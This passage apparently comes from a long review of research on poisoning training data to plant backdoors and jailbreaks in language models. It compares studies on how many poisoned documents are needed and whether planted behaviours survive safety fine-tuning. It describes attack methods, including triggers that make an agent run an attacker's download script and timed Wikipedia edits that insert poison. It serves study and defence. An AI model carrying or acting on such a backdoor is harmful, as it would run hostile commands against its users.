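# Backdoors and jailbreaks as evidence on whether a little training data can defeat safety fine-tuning

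## What safety fine-tuning is and what it would mean to defeat it

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers train these models in stages. The first stage yields a system that can continue almost any text, including text that nobody wants it to write. Later stages turn that system into an assistant. One part of them, safety fine-tuning, is meant to make the assistant refuse harmful requests and behave well. Since about 2023, researchers have reported many ways this training fails, some of which seem to need very little data, such as a few hundred planted documents or a short round of extra training. Whether a small amount of data can defeat safety fine-tuning depends on which of these failures one means and what the amount is compared to.

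### The training pipeline

Few developers publish their training data, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) itemises the data for a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that training adjusts).

Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. It adjusts the model's weights over a huge body of text so that, at each point, the token that came next becomes more likely. Olmo 3's pretraining mix holds 5.93 trillion tokens from 3.87 billion documents. Web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, make up 76% of the tokens, and most of the rest is academic papers and code. Filtering out spam, adult sites, foreign languages and heavy repetition, and removing duplicates, cut the web pages from 252.6 billion documents to 9.7 billion before the final selection. The remaining text is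 still too much for any team of people to read. Anyone who can publish a web page can in principle contribute to such a corpus. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia in time for the snapshots that dataset builders download.

Olmo 3 then goes through a mid-training stage of 100 billion tokens, with more mathematics and code and some instruction-style text, so pretraining is less separate from later training than the names suggest. Some researchers want to move alignment work into pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that discussion of AI in the training text can make a model better or worse aligned.

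Post-training is all the later training that produces the assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to produce the assistant's side of example conversations. A safety example pairs a harmful request with a refusal. The set for the Olmo 3 Instruct models has 2,152,112 prompts, of which about 110,000, or 5%, come from three safety datasets. Other prompts come from logs of real people talking to chatbots, and other companies' models wrote many of the answers. An attacker might be able to plant examples through any of these sources, or through the outside contractors whom developers hire to write examples. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) raises the contractor route but adds that nobody has studied its practicalities very well. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026)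 at Amazon assembled 9.01 million examples from 17 public datasets and used the records as released. They screened the mix for formatting faults and leaked benchmark questions, but those checks aren't designed to find planted behaviour. Proprietary sets may be harder to tamper with, since companies often check and curate them by hand, according to Zhang and colleagues.

Preference training works from comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people say which of two answers they prefer, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and further training pushes the assistant towards answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the second model and trains the assistant on pairs of answers, making the chosen one more likely relative to the rejected one. Olmo 3 Instruct's DPO set has 259,922 prompts, about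 a tenth of them from the safety datasets. For many of the pairs, no human compared the answers; the developers took the chosen answer from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller model. An attacker who wanted to corrupt this stage would swap the labels or compromise the people or models that supply them.

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks needs no example answers. The assistant writes several answers to the same problem, a program scores each one (for example, by checking whether the number matches or the code passes its tests), and training makes the better-than-average answers more likely. Where a program can't check the answers, another model can judge them. An attacker could target the problems, the tests or the judge. Olmo 3 Instruct used 171,950 prompts at this stage, covering mathematics, coding, precise instruction following and general chat. Safety is not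 one of the listed categories, yet when Ettinger and colleagues ran this stage for longer on their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, its safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6. Some of the general-chat prompts may bear on safety, but the result is a reason not to assume that only safety data affects safety behaviour.

The order of the training stages can also vary. Chang and colleagues ran RLHF last, after six rounds of other reinforcement learning, because a preference score is the reward a model can most easily learn to game.

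Post-training as a whole uses little data compared with earlier training. For SmolLM3, another open model, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports 8 trillion tokens of pretraining, 3.2 trillion of mid-training and 37.5 billion unique tokens of post-training, so post-training makes up about a third of one percent of the total. Safety data is only part of that share. If so little data can install refusals, it should not be very surprising if little data could also remove them, though experiments are needed to show whether it can.

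### Poisoning, backdoors and jailbreaks

Data poisoning means putting chosen examples into training data to change what the model does. In a fairly harmless case, Zhang and colleagues planted dialogues in which an assistant gets a simple fact wrong, for instance insisting that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. A model poisoned this way gives the wrong answer to anyone who asks.

A backdoor, or trojan, is narrower, because the trained-in behaviour appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Souly and colleagues trained a model to switch from English to German after a certain trigger. Without the trigger it carried on in English, so an ordinary test would have found nothing odd. A trigger can be as simple as a nonsense word that no normal user would type. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also finds long templates,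 topics and cues in another language in the literature, and suggests thinking of a trigger as any pattern that sets the behaviour off. A backdoor whose hidden behaviour is compliance with harmful requests is a jailbreak backdoor.

An ordinary jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-tuned model to do what its developers trained it to refuse, without changing the model's weights. For example, a pupil might get an answer from a homework tutor trained never to give one away by inventing a wrong answer, asking the tutor to mark it, and reading the right one in the correction. A jailbreak backdoor can look the same from the outside, since in both cases someone types an unusual string and the model complies. Researchers can tell the two apart by trying the same string on a model that was never trained on the data that planted the backdoor.

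### Four claims that often run together

People who say that safety fine-tuning is fragile may have any of these in mind:

1. Data planted before safety training survives it. Here the poison goes in first, usually through the web, and the developer then does all the safety training as normal. The property at issue is persistence, meaning that the planted behaviour outlasts later training on clean data. The best-known test, *Sleeper Agents* by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), planted its backdoors by fine-tuning rather than in pretraining.
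2. Data planted inside the safety set corrupts it. The safety training itself then teaches the wrong thing, in general or behind a trigger. This can also happen by accident. Zhang and colleagues used a well-known public set of human preferences for their own safety training and had to filter it first, because some of the answers that annotators had preferred were unsafe.
3. A few examples added afterwards undo it. Somebody takes a finished, safe model and trains it a little more, which goes by the name of harmful fine-tuning. Customers of a fine-tuning service can attempt this, and so can anyone who has downloaded a model's weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore holds that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to cover its behaviour after malicious fine-tuning.
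4. A prompt alone gets past it. This is the jailbreak.

Evidence for one of these does not carry over to the others, mainly because of timing. The effects of poisoned pretraining data have to survive everything the developer does next, whereas harmful fine-tuning comes last, so no later training repairs the damage. A model could therefore keep no trace of the poisoned data and still stop refusing harmful requests after a few hours of fine-tuning. Conceivably, poisoning could also succeed where harmful fine-tuning is impossible, because the developer never lets anyone else retrain the model. Li and colleagues also distinguish backdoors, which need a trigger, from what they call safety alignment drift, a general shift in the model's behaviour that needs none and can include refusing too much as well as too little. They note that one attack can produce both a backdoor and drift.

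Jailbreaks are different because they add no training data, so counting them as evidence that "a little data defeats safety training" is a category mistake. Li and colleagues leave prompt-only attacks out of their survey because those attacks change no parameters. A jailbreak may still reveal something about the training data, for example that the safety set contained nothing resembling the prompt that worked. But that would be a gap in what the developer put in, not evidence of how much bad data it would take to spoil a good safety set.

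### What counts as a small amount

Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents in a pretraining corpus were enough to create a simple backdoor in models of every size they tried. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, for a total of 420,000. This poison count (the absolute number of poisoned examples) was the same for every model, but the poison rate (their share of the data) fell from 0.0035% of training tokens for the model with 600 million parameters to 0.00016% for the one with 13 billion, because the larger model trained on over twenty times as much clean text.

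The choice between count and rate can reverse a verdict about risk. Zhang and colleagues set most of their attacks at a poison rate of 0.1%. In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's that would mean 5.9 billion tokens, more than twice all the text the corpus takes from Wikipedia and Wikibooks. An attacker who managed to alter 6.5% of that text would control roughly 160 million tokens. Measured against a 0.1% requirement this is hopeless. Measured against a fixed requirement of 420,000 tokens it is nearly 400 times more than enough. (Neither team trained on anything close to 5.9 trillion tokens, so the sum shows only how far the units can pull apart.)

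A category's share of the examples can also differ from its share of the tokens, since some examples are much longer than others. In Chang and colleagues' supervised fine-tuning data, general tool-use conversations make up 39.6% of the examples but 14.2% of the tokens the model learns from, while mathematics makes up 12.7% of the examples and 29.4% of those tokens.

The amount of data can also be measured by how many gradient steps it influences. In each step, the model processes a batch of examples and its weights are updated once. A hundred poisoned examples spread one to a batch influence a hundred updates, while the same hundred packed fifty to a batch influence two. Souly and colleagues found that when they packed the poison more densely, the model needed more poisoned examples to learn the backdoor. They speculate that what matters is the number of successive updates that include some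 poison. Repeating the data also increases the number of updates each example influences. Chang and colleagues went through their fine-tuning data three times, so a bad example in it would have influenced three updates.

The share of bad examples depends on the total they are measured against. A hundred bad examples would be about 0.09% of the safety prompts in Olmo 3 Instruct's supervised set and about 0.005% of the whole set. If somebody instead downloads the finished model and trains it on only those hundred examples, the poison rate is 100%. A study of harmful fine-tuning can therefore use very few examples and still have a poison rate of 100%, so its result is weak evidence about the effect of a hundred bad examples mixed with two million good ones.

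### How experimenters decide that an attack worked

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test attempts in which the unwanted behaviour appears. Studies differ in what they count as success, even for the simplest attacks. Zhang's and Souly's teams both planted backdoors that make a model produce gibberish, and both detected it using perplexity, which is roughly how improbable each token of a text is according to a language model. Zhang and colleagues counted a response as gibberish when its perplexity exceeded 100, which means the average token had a probability below 1%. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful when adding the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

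Another model normally judges the answers to harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues used a safety classifier, Llama-Guard-2, and Souly and colleagues used GPT-4o with a grading prompt. Answers that neither refuse nor help are hard to score. Zhang and colleagues give an example from a model with a jailbreak backdoor, which agrees to write a hateful speech after the trigger but then writes nonsense. The attack succeeded if the test is for refusals, but not if it is for harm, because the answer is unusable.

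The number of tries an attacker gets also matters. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, at least one of *k* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, so a 5% success rate per attempt becomes about 40% over ten. For an attack that makes a model leak its confidential instructions, Zhang and colleagues scored the worst leak in ten responses, reasoning that a real attacker could ask again. This is a fair measure of what a determined attacker could get, but it overstates what one response gives away. Any comparison between studies should label which figures are the best of many attempts and which come from a single attempt.

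These rates mean little without controls. For a backdoor, the experimenter has to run the poisoned model on prompts without the trigger, because a model that misbehaves everywhere is simply broken. Souly and colleagues call the share of normal responses on these prompts clean accuracy. They also test near-miss triggers to see how precisely the model has learned the pattern. The experimenter should run an unpoisoned model on prompts with the trigger too, in case the odd string confuses any model. Results can vary by chance, so Souly and colleagues trained each of their 24 main pretraining set-ups three times with different random seeds, for 72 models in all.

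Harmful fine-tuning needs a different comparison, with the same model retrained on the same number of harmless examples. Li and colleagues report that harmless examples alone can weaken an assistant model's safety training, so without this comparison we can't tell whether the content of the harmful examples caused the damage or retraining would have caused it anyway.

Measuring whether a backdoor persists requires testing the model both before and after the clean training. The earlier test is difficult because a model fresh from pretraining does not yet hold conversations, and most of the behaviours of interest only show up in conversation. Zhang and colleagues could offer only qualitative examples from that stage. When a backdoor planted in pretraining does not show up in the finished assistant, safety training may have removed it, or the model may never have learned it.

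## Experiments that poison pretraining data before safety training

The direct way to test whether the effects of planted data survive safety training is to pretrain a model on a poisoned corpus, put it through the usual later training stages and test the resulting assistant. Few groups have done this, because every new condition needs another pretraining run. Zhang and colleagues did it first, in 2024. Souly and colleagues followed in 2025 with larger models, but did not train most of them beyond pretraining. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in an agent, a model that carries out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. The teams planted different behaviours and measured them at different points in training, so their headline figures are comparable only after some conversion.

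### Four behaviours at a poison rate of 0.1%

Zhang and colleagues pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. The text came from Dolma, the corpus used to train the Allen Institute's original OLMo models. Poisoned documents, scattered at random through the corpus, made up 0.1% of the tokens, or 100 million per model. Each model's poison targeted only one behaviour. The team then fine-tuned all the models on helpful conversations and safe answers to harmful requests, and ran DPO on the same datasets.

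The poisoned documents were written as chats between a user and an assistant. A real attacker would not know which markers a developer will later use to separate the speakers, so the team used the chat formats of five existing models and excluded their own assistant's format. A planted behaviour could therefore reach the finished assistant only if it carried over from those formats to the assistant's own.

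The gibberish backdoor survived both stages of post-training. When the trigger was present, poisoned models still answered up to 100% of prompts with gibberish. Without the trigger, their answers looked just like those of clean models.

A second backdoor made the model repeat its context, which could expose a company's confidential instructions. Clean models also leak their instructions when prompted cleverly, so the team tested them with a handcrafted extraction prompt for comparison. The backdoor leaked slightly less than the handcrafted prompt at 604 million parameters and more in models above 1 billion.

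The third attack had no trigger. The team chose 50 pairs of rival products and 50 factual comparisons, and planted dialogues that always favoured one side, which in the factual comparisons was the wrong one. For each comparison, they put 40 questions in the poisoned data and held back 10 for testing. After post-training, the poisoned models gave the planted answer a higher probability than the opposite answer more often than clean models did. This shift in probabilities is a weaker effect than giving the planted answer every time.

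The jailbreak backdoor failed. Its poisoned chats paired a harmful request and the trigger with an unsafe answer, but after post-training the trigger did not make the poisoned models measurably less safe than clean ones. It did change their output, which was often incoherent. Zhang and colleagues first concluded that safety fine-tuning had overwritten the backdoor. They later proposed instead that, at this poison rate, the models could not reliably give a coherent answer to a triggered harmful request even before safety training. The few samples they published from that stage fit the later explanation. A 7-billion-parameter model repeated a 50-token prompt word for word and argued persuasively for the planted printer brand, but its reply to a triggered harmful request rambled. So we can't count this result as a success for safety training.

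The models may have failed to learn the jailbreak backdoor partly because they were undertrained. Their training corpus was about 5% the size of the one used for the full OLMo models, and the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on eight standard benchmarks, against 63% for the fully trained version. A more capable model might have learned the backdoor from the same poison.

Because of the cost, the team tried lower poison rates only for the gibberish backdoor. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and the backdoor clearly survived post-training at 0.001%, which is one million tokens out of 100 billion. The lowest rate they tried was 0.0001%, or 100,000 tokens.

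### A fixed number of documents

Every model in that experiment was trained on the same amount of text, so the number of poisoned tokens and their share of the corpus rose together. Souly and colleagues varied the two separately. They trained each model on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using training compute efficiently, so their 600-million-parameter model got about 12 billion tokens and their 13-billion-parameter model 260 billion. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double the usual amount. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the corpus for each of these eight combinations of model size and corpus size. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a long run of random tokens.

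At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to install the gibberish backdoor, and the trigger then raised perplexity by more than 200, four times the team's threshold for success. The backdoor failed with 100 documents. Large and small models learned the backdoor at similar points in training, after seeing about the same number of poisoned documents, even though the large models had read far more clean text by then.

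None of these 72 models went through post-training, and Souly and colleagues say they did not assess whether such backdoors would persist through realistic safety training. The figure of 250 documents is therefore evidence of how little data can install a behaviour in pretraining, but not of whether safety training would remove it. Producing gibberish is also very different from helping with a harmful request. The team chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without post-training.

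To check that the result was not peculiar to gibberish, the team planted the backdoor that switches the output from English to German. They resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters and published intermediate checkpoints, to save money. The backdoor worked about equally well at poison rates between 0.1% and 5% once the model had been trained on the same number of poisoned examples. In another test, they trained checkpoints from three points in the original run on batches made entirely of poison. Four batches were enough each time, regardless of how much clean text the model had already been trained on. At 1,024 sequences per batch, that is about 4,100 poisoned examples, more than sixteen times 250. Packing the poison so densely wastes examples, which may explain some of the difference, but the result is still a reason not to assume that 250 examples are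 enough for every backdoor.

The team did test whether the backdoor persisted in the language-switch models. When they resumed training on clean text, for at least 1,700 more steps, the backdoor faded slowly. The rate depended on how they had mixed the poison into the batches, even though every mixture had reached nearly perfect success beforehand. The team then tried what they call simulated alignment, in which German stood in for harmful output. They wrote 2,000 German questions with English answers and trained the models on them. After 250 steps the backdoor almost never fired, whether or not the model had first gone through instruction tuning on 52,000 general examples.

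Souly and colleagues describe this as their pretraining attacks failing to persist through post-training. That's true of the experiment, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary safety training than it seems, because the clean data taught the exact opposite of the planted behaviour. A developer could write such a dataset without knowing the trigger, but would have no reason to unless they already suspected that the model had a hidden habit of answering in German.

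### A planted command in an agent

Hu and colleagues planted a behaviour with more serious consequences. Their agent turns requests into terminal commands. The planted command downloads and runs a script from an address the attacker controls. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time, so the command could do something new after the model's release, even though the model learned a fixed line of text during pretraining.

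The team trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on the same 100 billion tokens of filtered web text. None of the post-training data was poisoned. Post-training began with supervised fine-tuning on about 135,000 examples, half of them terminal tasks, plus about 15,000 safety examples. The team then used DPO on 9,369 pairs of safety preferences, followed by reinforcement learning on 200 terminal tasks that a program could check.

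The experiments compared two kinds of trigger. The rare trigger was a string of characters that doesn't occur in ordinary text, so an attacker would have to place it somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The ordinary trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, so a user at that company could set it off with a normal request, without the attacker doing anything more.

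Hu and colleagues also compared two ways of writing the poison. One imitated chats in which the assistant responds to the trigger with the command, much as Zhang's team had done. The other described the connection in ordinary prose, like software documentation. At a 0.1% poison rate, the final 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command for 92.7% of prompts with the ordinary trigger when the poison was prose, and for 3.2% when it was chats. They suggest that the model learns something like a fact from prose and can apply it in any format, whereas from chats it learns a response pattern that later chats easily replace. But the model had barely learned the chat poison to begin with, so this comparison can't separate how well each kind of poison was learned from how well it survived later training.

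These are the results for the prose poison at 0.1%, after all post-training:

| Model size | Trigger | Command appears in at least one of 32 tries (range over three seeds) | Command appears in a single try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Ordinary | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | Ordinary | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | Ordinary | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% |
| 0.6 billion | Rare | 2.1% (0.0–3.6%) | 0.1% |
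| 1.7 billion | Rare | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | Rare | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) | 1.8% |

The 92.7% figure counts a prompt as a success if any of 32 tries works. Hu and colleagues defend this measure by arguing that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. On a single try the figure is 50.9%, which is still alarming. For the rare trigger, successes cluster in a minority of prompts that set the agent off repeatedly, and the agent seems almost immune to the rest. If every try had the same independent 1.8% chance of success, about 44% of prompts would succeed at least once in 32 tries, but only 10.5% did.

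The controls are strong. Clean models never produced the command, with or without the trigger. Poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of tries on matching tasks without the trigger, and scored about the same as clean models on ordinary benchmarks (58.5% against 58.3% for the largest models). A try counted as a success if the output contained the command. A separate model judged that over 90% of these outputs would have worked if pasted into a terminal.

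Clean fine-tuning made the backdoor work more often in the 4-billion-parameter models. Straight after pretraining, they produced the command for an average of 30.2% of prompts with the ordinary trigger. The rate ranged from 1.3% to 85.0% between seeds, so a test at that stage could have missed the backdoor. The average rose to 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, then was 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. It probably rose because a freshly pretrained model hasn't yet been trained on the format in which an agent receives requests.

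The backdoor was much weaker at lower poisoning rates. With the rare trigger and the largest model, the success rate within 32 tries fell from 20.0% at a 0.1% poisoning rate to 0.8% at 0.01%, and was 1.4% at 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. Each figure comes from one training run. At the 0.0005% poisoning rate, the success rate on a single try was 0.07%. This effect is probably real, because the success rate on the same tasks without the trigger was zero, but it is much weaker than the paper's headline result.

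### Converting between counts and shares

The poison rate by tokens is *N* × *L* / *T*, where *N* is the number of poisoned documents, *L* is their average length in tokens, and *T* is the number of tokens in the corpus. By this measure, 250 documents make up 0.00016% of the corpus for Souly's largest model.

Hu and colleagues give no document count for their main 0.1% condition, but they report that 50,000 documents made up 0.01% of the same corpus. At that ratio, 0.1% is about 500,000 documents of roughly 200 tokens each. This matches the 500,000 possible combinations in their recipe for the poison, which uses 20 domains, 500 topics per domain and 50 writing styles.

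| Experiment | Poisoned documents | Poisoned tokens | Share of corpus | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, 13 billion parameters, gibberish | 250 | 420,000 | 0.00016% | Backdoor works; no post-training |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion, ordinary trigger | about 500,000 | 100 million | 0.1% | 92.7% within 32 tries |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion, rare trigger | 50,000 | 10 million | 0.01% | 0.8% within 32 tries |
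| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion, rare trigger | 2,500 | 500,000 | 0.0005% | 1.4% within 32 tries |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion, ordinary trigger | 250 | 50,000 | 0.00005% | 0.0% within 32 tries |

The agent experiment poisoned a small share of the pretraining data, but it used about 2,000 times as many poisoned documents as the gibberish backdoor. The "250 documents" figure comes from the gibberish experiment and the "92% attack success" figure from the agent experiment, so quoting them together conflates two results obtained with very different amounts of poison.

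With 250 documents, Hu and colleagues got a 0.0% success rate in all five runs, across three model sizes and both triggers. Their documents were about an eighth as long as Souly's and the behaviour was harder to learn, so this is not a straightforward failure to replicate Souly's finding. Hu's run with 2,500 documents was closer to Souly's in poisoned tokens, and its success rate was barely above zero. The number of documents required therefore seems to depend heavily on the behaviour, with gibberish among those that need the fewest. Souly's and Zhang's gibberish results agree fairly well when measured in poisoned tokens. Souly's threshold is between 168,000 and 420,000 tokens, and Zhang's lowest clearly successful amount was one million, although Zhang's models also had to keep the backdoor through post-training.

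Hu and colleagues' experiments can't settle whether a more complex backdoor also needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, as a gibberish backdoor apparently does. Their main runs used the same corpus for every model size, so the number of poisoned documents and their share of the corpus always changed together. Some extra runs varied the size of the corpus, but the results are erratic. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, success within 32 tries was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. The middle model's rate was higher than that of any of its three counterparts with ten times as much poison, although those also trained on two and a half times as much text. Each condition had only one seed, and results differed greatly between seeds elsewhere, so I would not read a trend into these numbers in either direction.

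For large models, it matters a great deal whether poisoning takes a fixed number of documents or a fixed share of the training data. If it takes 500,000 documents regardless of corpus size, they would make up about 0.0017% of the text in a corpus the size of Olmo 3's. If it takes 0.1% of the text, an attacker would need roughly 30 million documents of the same length.

### Whether safety data removes only what it addresses

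Safety training may overwrite planted compliance with harmful requests, because it trains the model to refuse them, but leave intact any planted behaviour it never addresses. This hypothesis would explain much of the pattern in the results so far, though none of the experiments was designed to test it.

The part about unaddressed behaviours has decent support. The safety data in Zhang's experiment taught models to decline harmful requests, and had nothing to do with gibberish, repeated prompts or printer brands. Those effects survived. In Hu's experiment the DPO stage consisted entirely of safety preferences and moved the success rate by less than a percentage point. Souly's Pythia models offer a contrast within one kind of backdoor: 1,700 steps of general text, or about 1.7 million sequences, only wore the language switch down, while 2,000 examples aimed squarely at it almost eliminated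 it. (The two treatments also differed in learning rate and format, so the aim of the data may not be the whole explanation.)

However, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* provides a counterexample. In it, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted preferences between rival companies, such as Boeing over Airbus, in models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, then fine-tuned the models on clean chat and safety data. That data presumably contained little about aircraft makers, but the planted preference still shrank. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the 709-million-parameter model less than 15%. Behaviours that safety data never addresses can evidently fade through general retraining, so it is too strong to say that safety training leaves them alone.

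This also complicates the claim that bigger models are more vulnerable. In Hu's main runs, attack success rose with model size. In Graf's, the effect was fairly stable across sizes after pretraining, but larger models lost more of it in fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues saw a clear pattern with size only for the prompt-repeating backdoor. A mild preference and an exact command may behave differently, and nobody has yet tested both in the same pipeline. Even Hu's largest model is far smaller than commercial ones, so extending either trend to that scale is guesswork.

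Pretraining experiments give almost no support to the claim that safety data overwrites compliance planted by poisoned data. Zhang's jailbreak backdoor probably never worked, and Souly's German answers are only a stand-in for harmful ones. Souly and colleagues also explain that a jailbreak backdoor can't be measured right after pretraining, because the model has not yet learned to refuse and will continue a harmful text with or without a trigger. The backdoor shows up only once safety training has taught the model to refuse harmful requests that lack the trigger. To succeed, the poison has to keep this refusal from generalizing to prompts that contain the trigger.

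A proper test would need a model that can answer harmful requests coherently after pretraining, and enough poisoned data to tie such answers to the trigger. The experimenter could then give one copy ordinary safety training and another the same amount of post-training without refusals. If the backdoor disappeared only in the first copy, that would support the hypothesis. So far, no pretraining experiment has shown planted data making a safety-trained model helpfully comply with harmful requests. Several planted behaviours have survived safety training, though, and an agent that runs a stranger's script is arguably a worse outcome than many failures to refuse.

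### Getting poison into a real corpus

In all these experiments the researchers put the poison into the corpus themselves, but an outsider has to get it there through the web. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues studied this step in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). Most earlier researchers on poisoning had taken it for granted.

One of the two weaknesses they found is in datasets that are lists of web addresses, from which each user downloads the content afresh. If the registration of a site on the list has lapsed, anyone can buy the name and serve different content. The team calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of either of two large image datasets in 2023. This weakness matters less for language models, whose developers often work from stored copies of text.

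An attacker could also get bad text into those stored copies. Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but the process that copied the site for bulk download went through the articles in a predictable order. A well-timed edit could therefore enter the copy before an editor removed it from the live page, and the copy would keep it permanently. Carlini and colleagues told Wikipedia about the problem and proposed copying pages in random order, or waiting long enough for trusted editors' corrections to arrive. At the time, they knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset.

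How much of a corpus an attacker could poison by editing Wikipedia depends on Wikipedia's share of that corpus. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the 6.5% of Wikipedia that an attacker could alter by Wikipedia's 4.3% share of the OLMo corpus. That gives about 0.27% of the pretraining data, well above the 0.1% they poisoned in their experiments. In Olmo 3's much larger corpus, the same 6.5% of Wikipedia would make up around 0.003% of the data, roughly a hundredth as much.

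Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that a comment planted in a public comment section on a random web page would end up in training data. In a sample of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, 3.4% had comments. When the team replaced existing comments with planted ones in the stored copies, 71.9% of the planted comments survived the conversion from web page to plain text. Of those, 5.5% passed the filters used for Olmo 3's corpus, which include checks for repetition, language and quality. Multiplying the three probabilities (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055) gives about 0.13%.

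At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the final corpus must try about 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting. Hu's 500,000 documents would require nearly 400 million pages, and a campaign of that size would be much more conspicuous. An attacker who skipped pages without comments would need fewer attempts. But Graf's team worked on stored pages, for ethical reasons, so the estimate doesn't account for spam filters or moderators who delete comments before a crawler arrives.

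The poison in this estimate also differs from the poison in the 250-document result. Graf's planted comments averaged 37.5 words, perhaps 50 tokens, and read like ordinary questions and answers, while Souly's documents averaged 1,680 tokens and were largely gibberish. So 250 pages with a short comment on each would carry only about 3% as much poison as Souly's 250 documents, and a comment long enough to match would look nothing like the ones that passed the filters. Someone could probably get poison into a corpus this way, but no published experiment has taken a backdoor from a public comment section all the way to a finished assistant.

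### What filtering can remove

Filters remove most planted comments, but also most ordinary ones. Graf and colleagues found that 7.2% of pages with their natural comments passed the filters, compared with 5.5% of pages with planted ones, a difference they do not consider significant. The filters are designed to remove poor text, so poison written in good English is about as likely to pass as other web text.

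Zhang and colleagues expect that perplexity filters could catch gibberish poison and toxicity filters could catch some of the harmful chats used to plant a jailbreak backdoor. They think the prompt-repeating dialogues and the planted preferences would get past most filters. Hu's prose poison is even harder to catch because it has no chat formatting to search for, and the version with the ordinary trigger has no strange string either.

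Rewriting may be another obstacle, since some developers have a model paraphrase web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues tested this, rewriting removed the signal from gibberish and prompt-repeating poison but preserved about two thirds of the planted claims about companies. The backdoor that needs the least data in the laboratory therefore seems to be among the easiest to lose when a real corpus is prepared. Natural-sounding poison can survive processing, but that sort of poison needed far more documents in Hu's experiment and faded in Graf's.

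Searching the training data for a known bad phrase may miss poisoned text that teaches the model that phrase. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught language models to give a secret response to a secret prompt, though neither appeared in the training data. They used an optimisation method to find other text that would push the model towards the secret during training, and less than 0.005% of the tokens had to be poisoned. The technique was meant to let a dataset's owner prove that someone had trained on the data, with odds of a false match below 1 in 10^55. The secrets were arbitrary sequences, so the result is a reason to doubt that phrase searches are sufficient, but it isn't evidence that hidden text can defeat safety training.

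A partial filter still helps by forcing the attacker to plant more poison. If a backdoor needs 250 documents, the attacker has to plant 2,500 when the filter removes 90% of poisoned documents and 25,000 when it removes 99%. Whether that is enough depends on how easily the attacker can add more. Hu and colleagues argue that filters would need to catch nearly all the poison, and that monitoring an agent's actions is more practical. The agent still has to issue a harmful command whatever the trigger was, so a sandbox, a list of permitted commands or a request for human approval can stop it. These controls protect against harmful actions but do little about a planted belief or a leaked prompt.

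Developers can also test their defences on poison they know is there. Zhang and colleagues proposed putting harmless backdoors into large pretraining runs at several rates and checking which remain at the end. *Gaperon* (2025) took a similar approach with a suite of English and French models. Its developers scattered two types of harmless poison through the pretraining data, including triggers that switch the output language, and released the models so that other researchers can try to detect the poison.

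## Experiments that poison the safety and instruction data

For an attacker with access, post-training data is in some ways easier to poison than the web. The datasets are much smaller, less training follows before release, and the poisoned examples can demonstrate the unwanted behaviour in an actual conversation. Access is the hard part, since it takes a dishonest annotator or contractor, or a public dataset that somebody has tampered with. Unlike the pretraining experiments, experiments at this stage have produced assistants that refuse harmful requests as usual but answer them when a trigger is present.

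### Mislabelled preferences

Rando and Tramèr ran an early test in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023). They imagined a dishonest annotator on an RLHF project who writes a harmful request, adds a secret trigger word at the end, and marks the more harmful of two answers as better. They simulated this by adding the trigger to some of the prompts in a public set of roughly 42,500 harmlessness comparisons and swapping the labels on the answers to those prompts.

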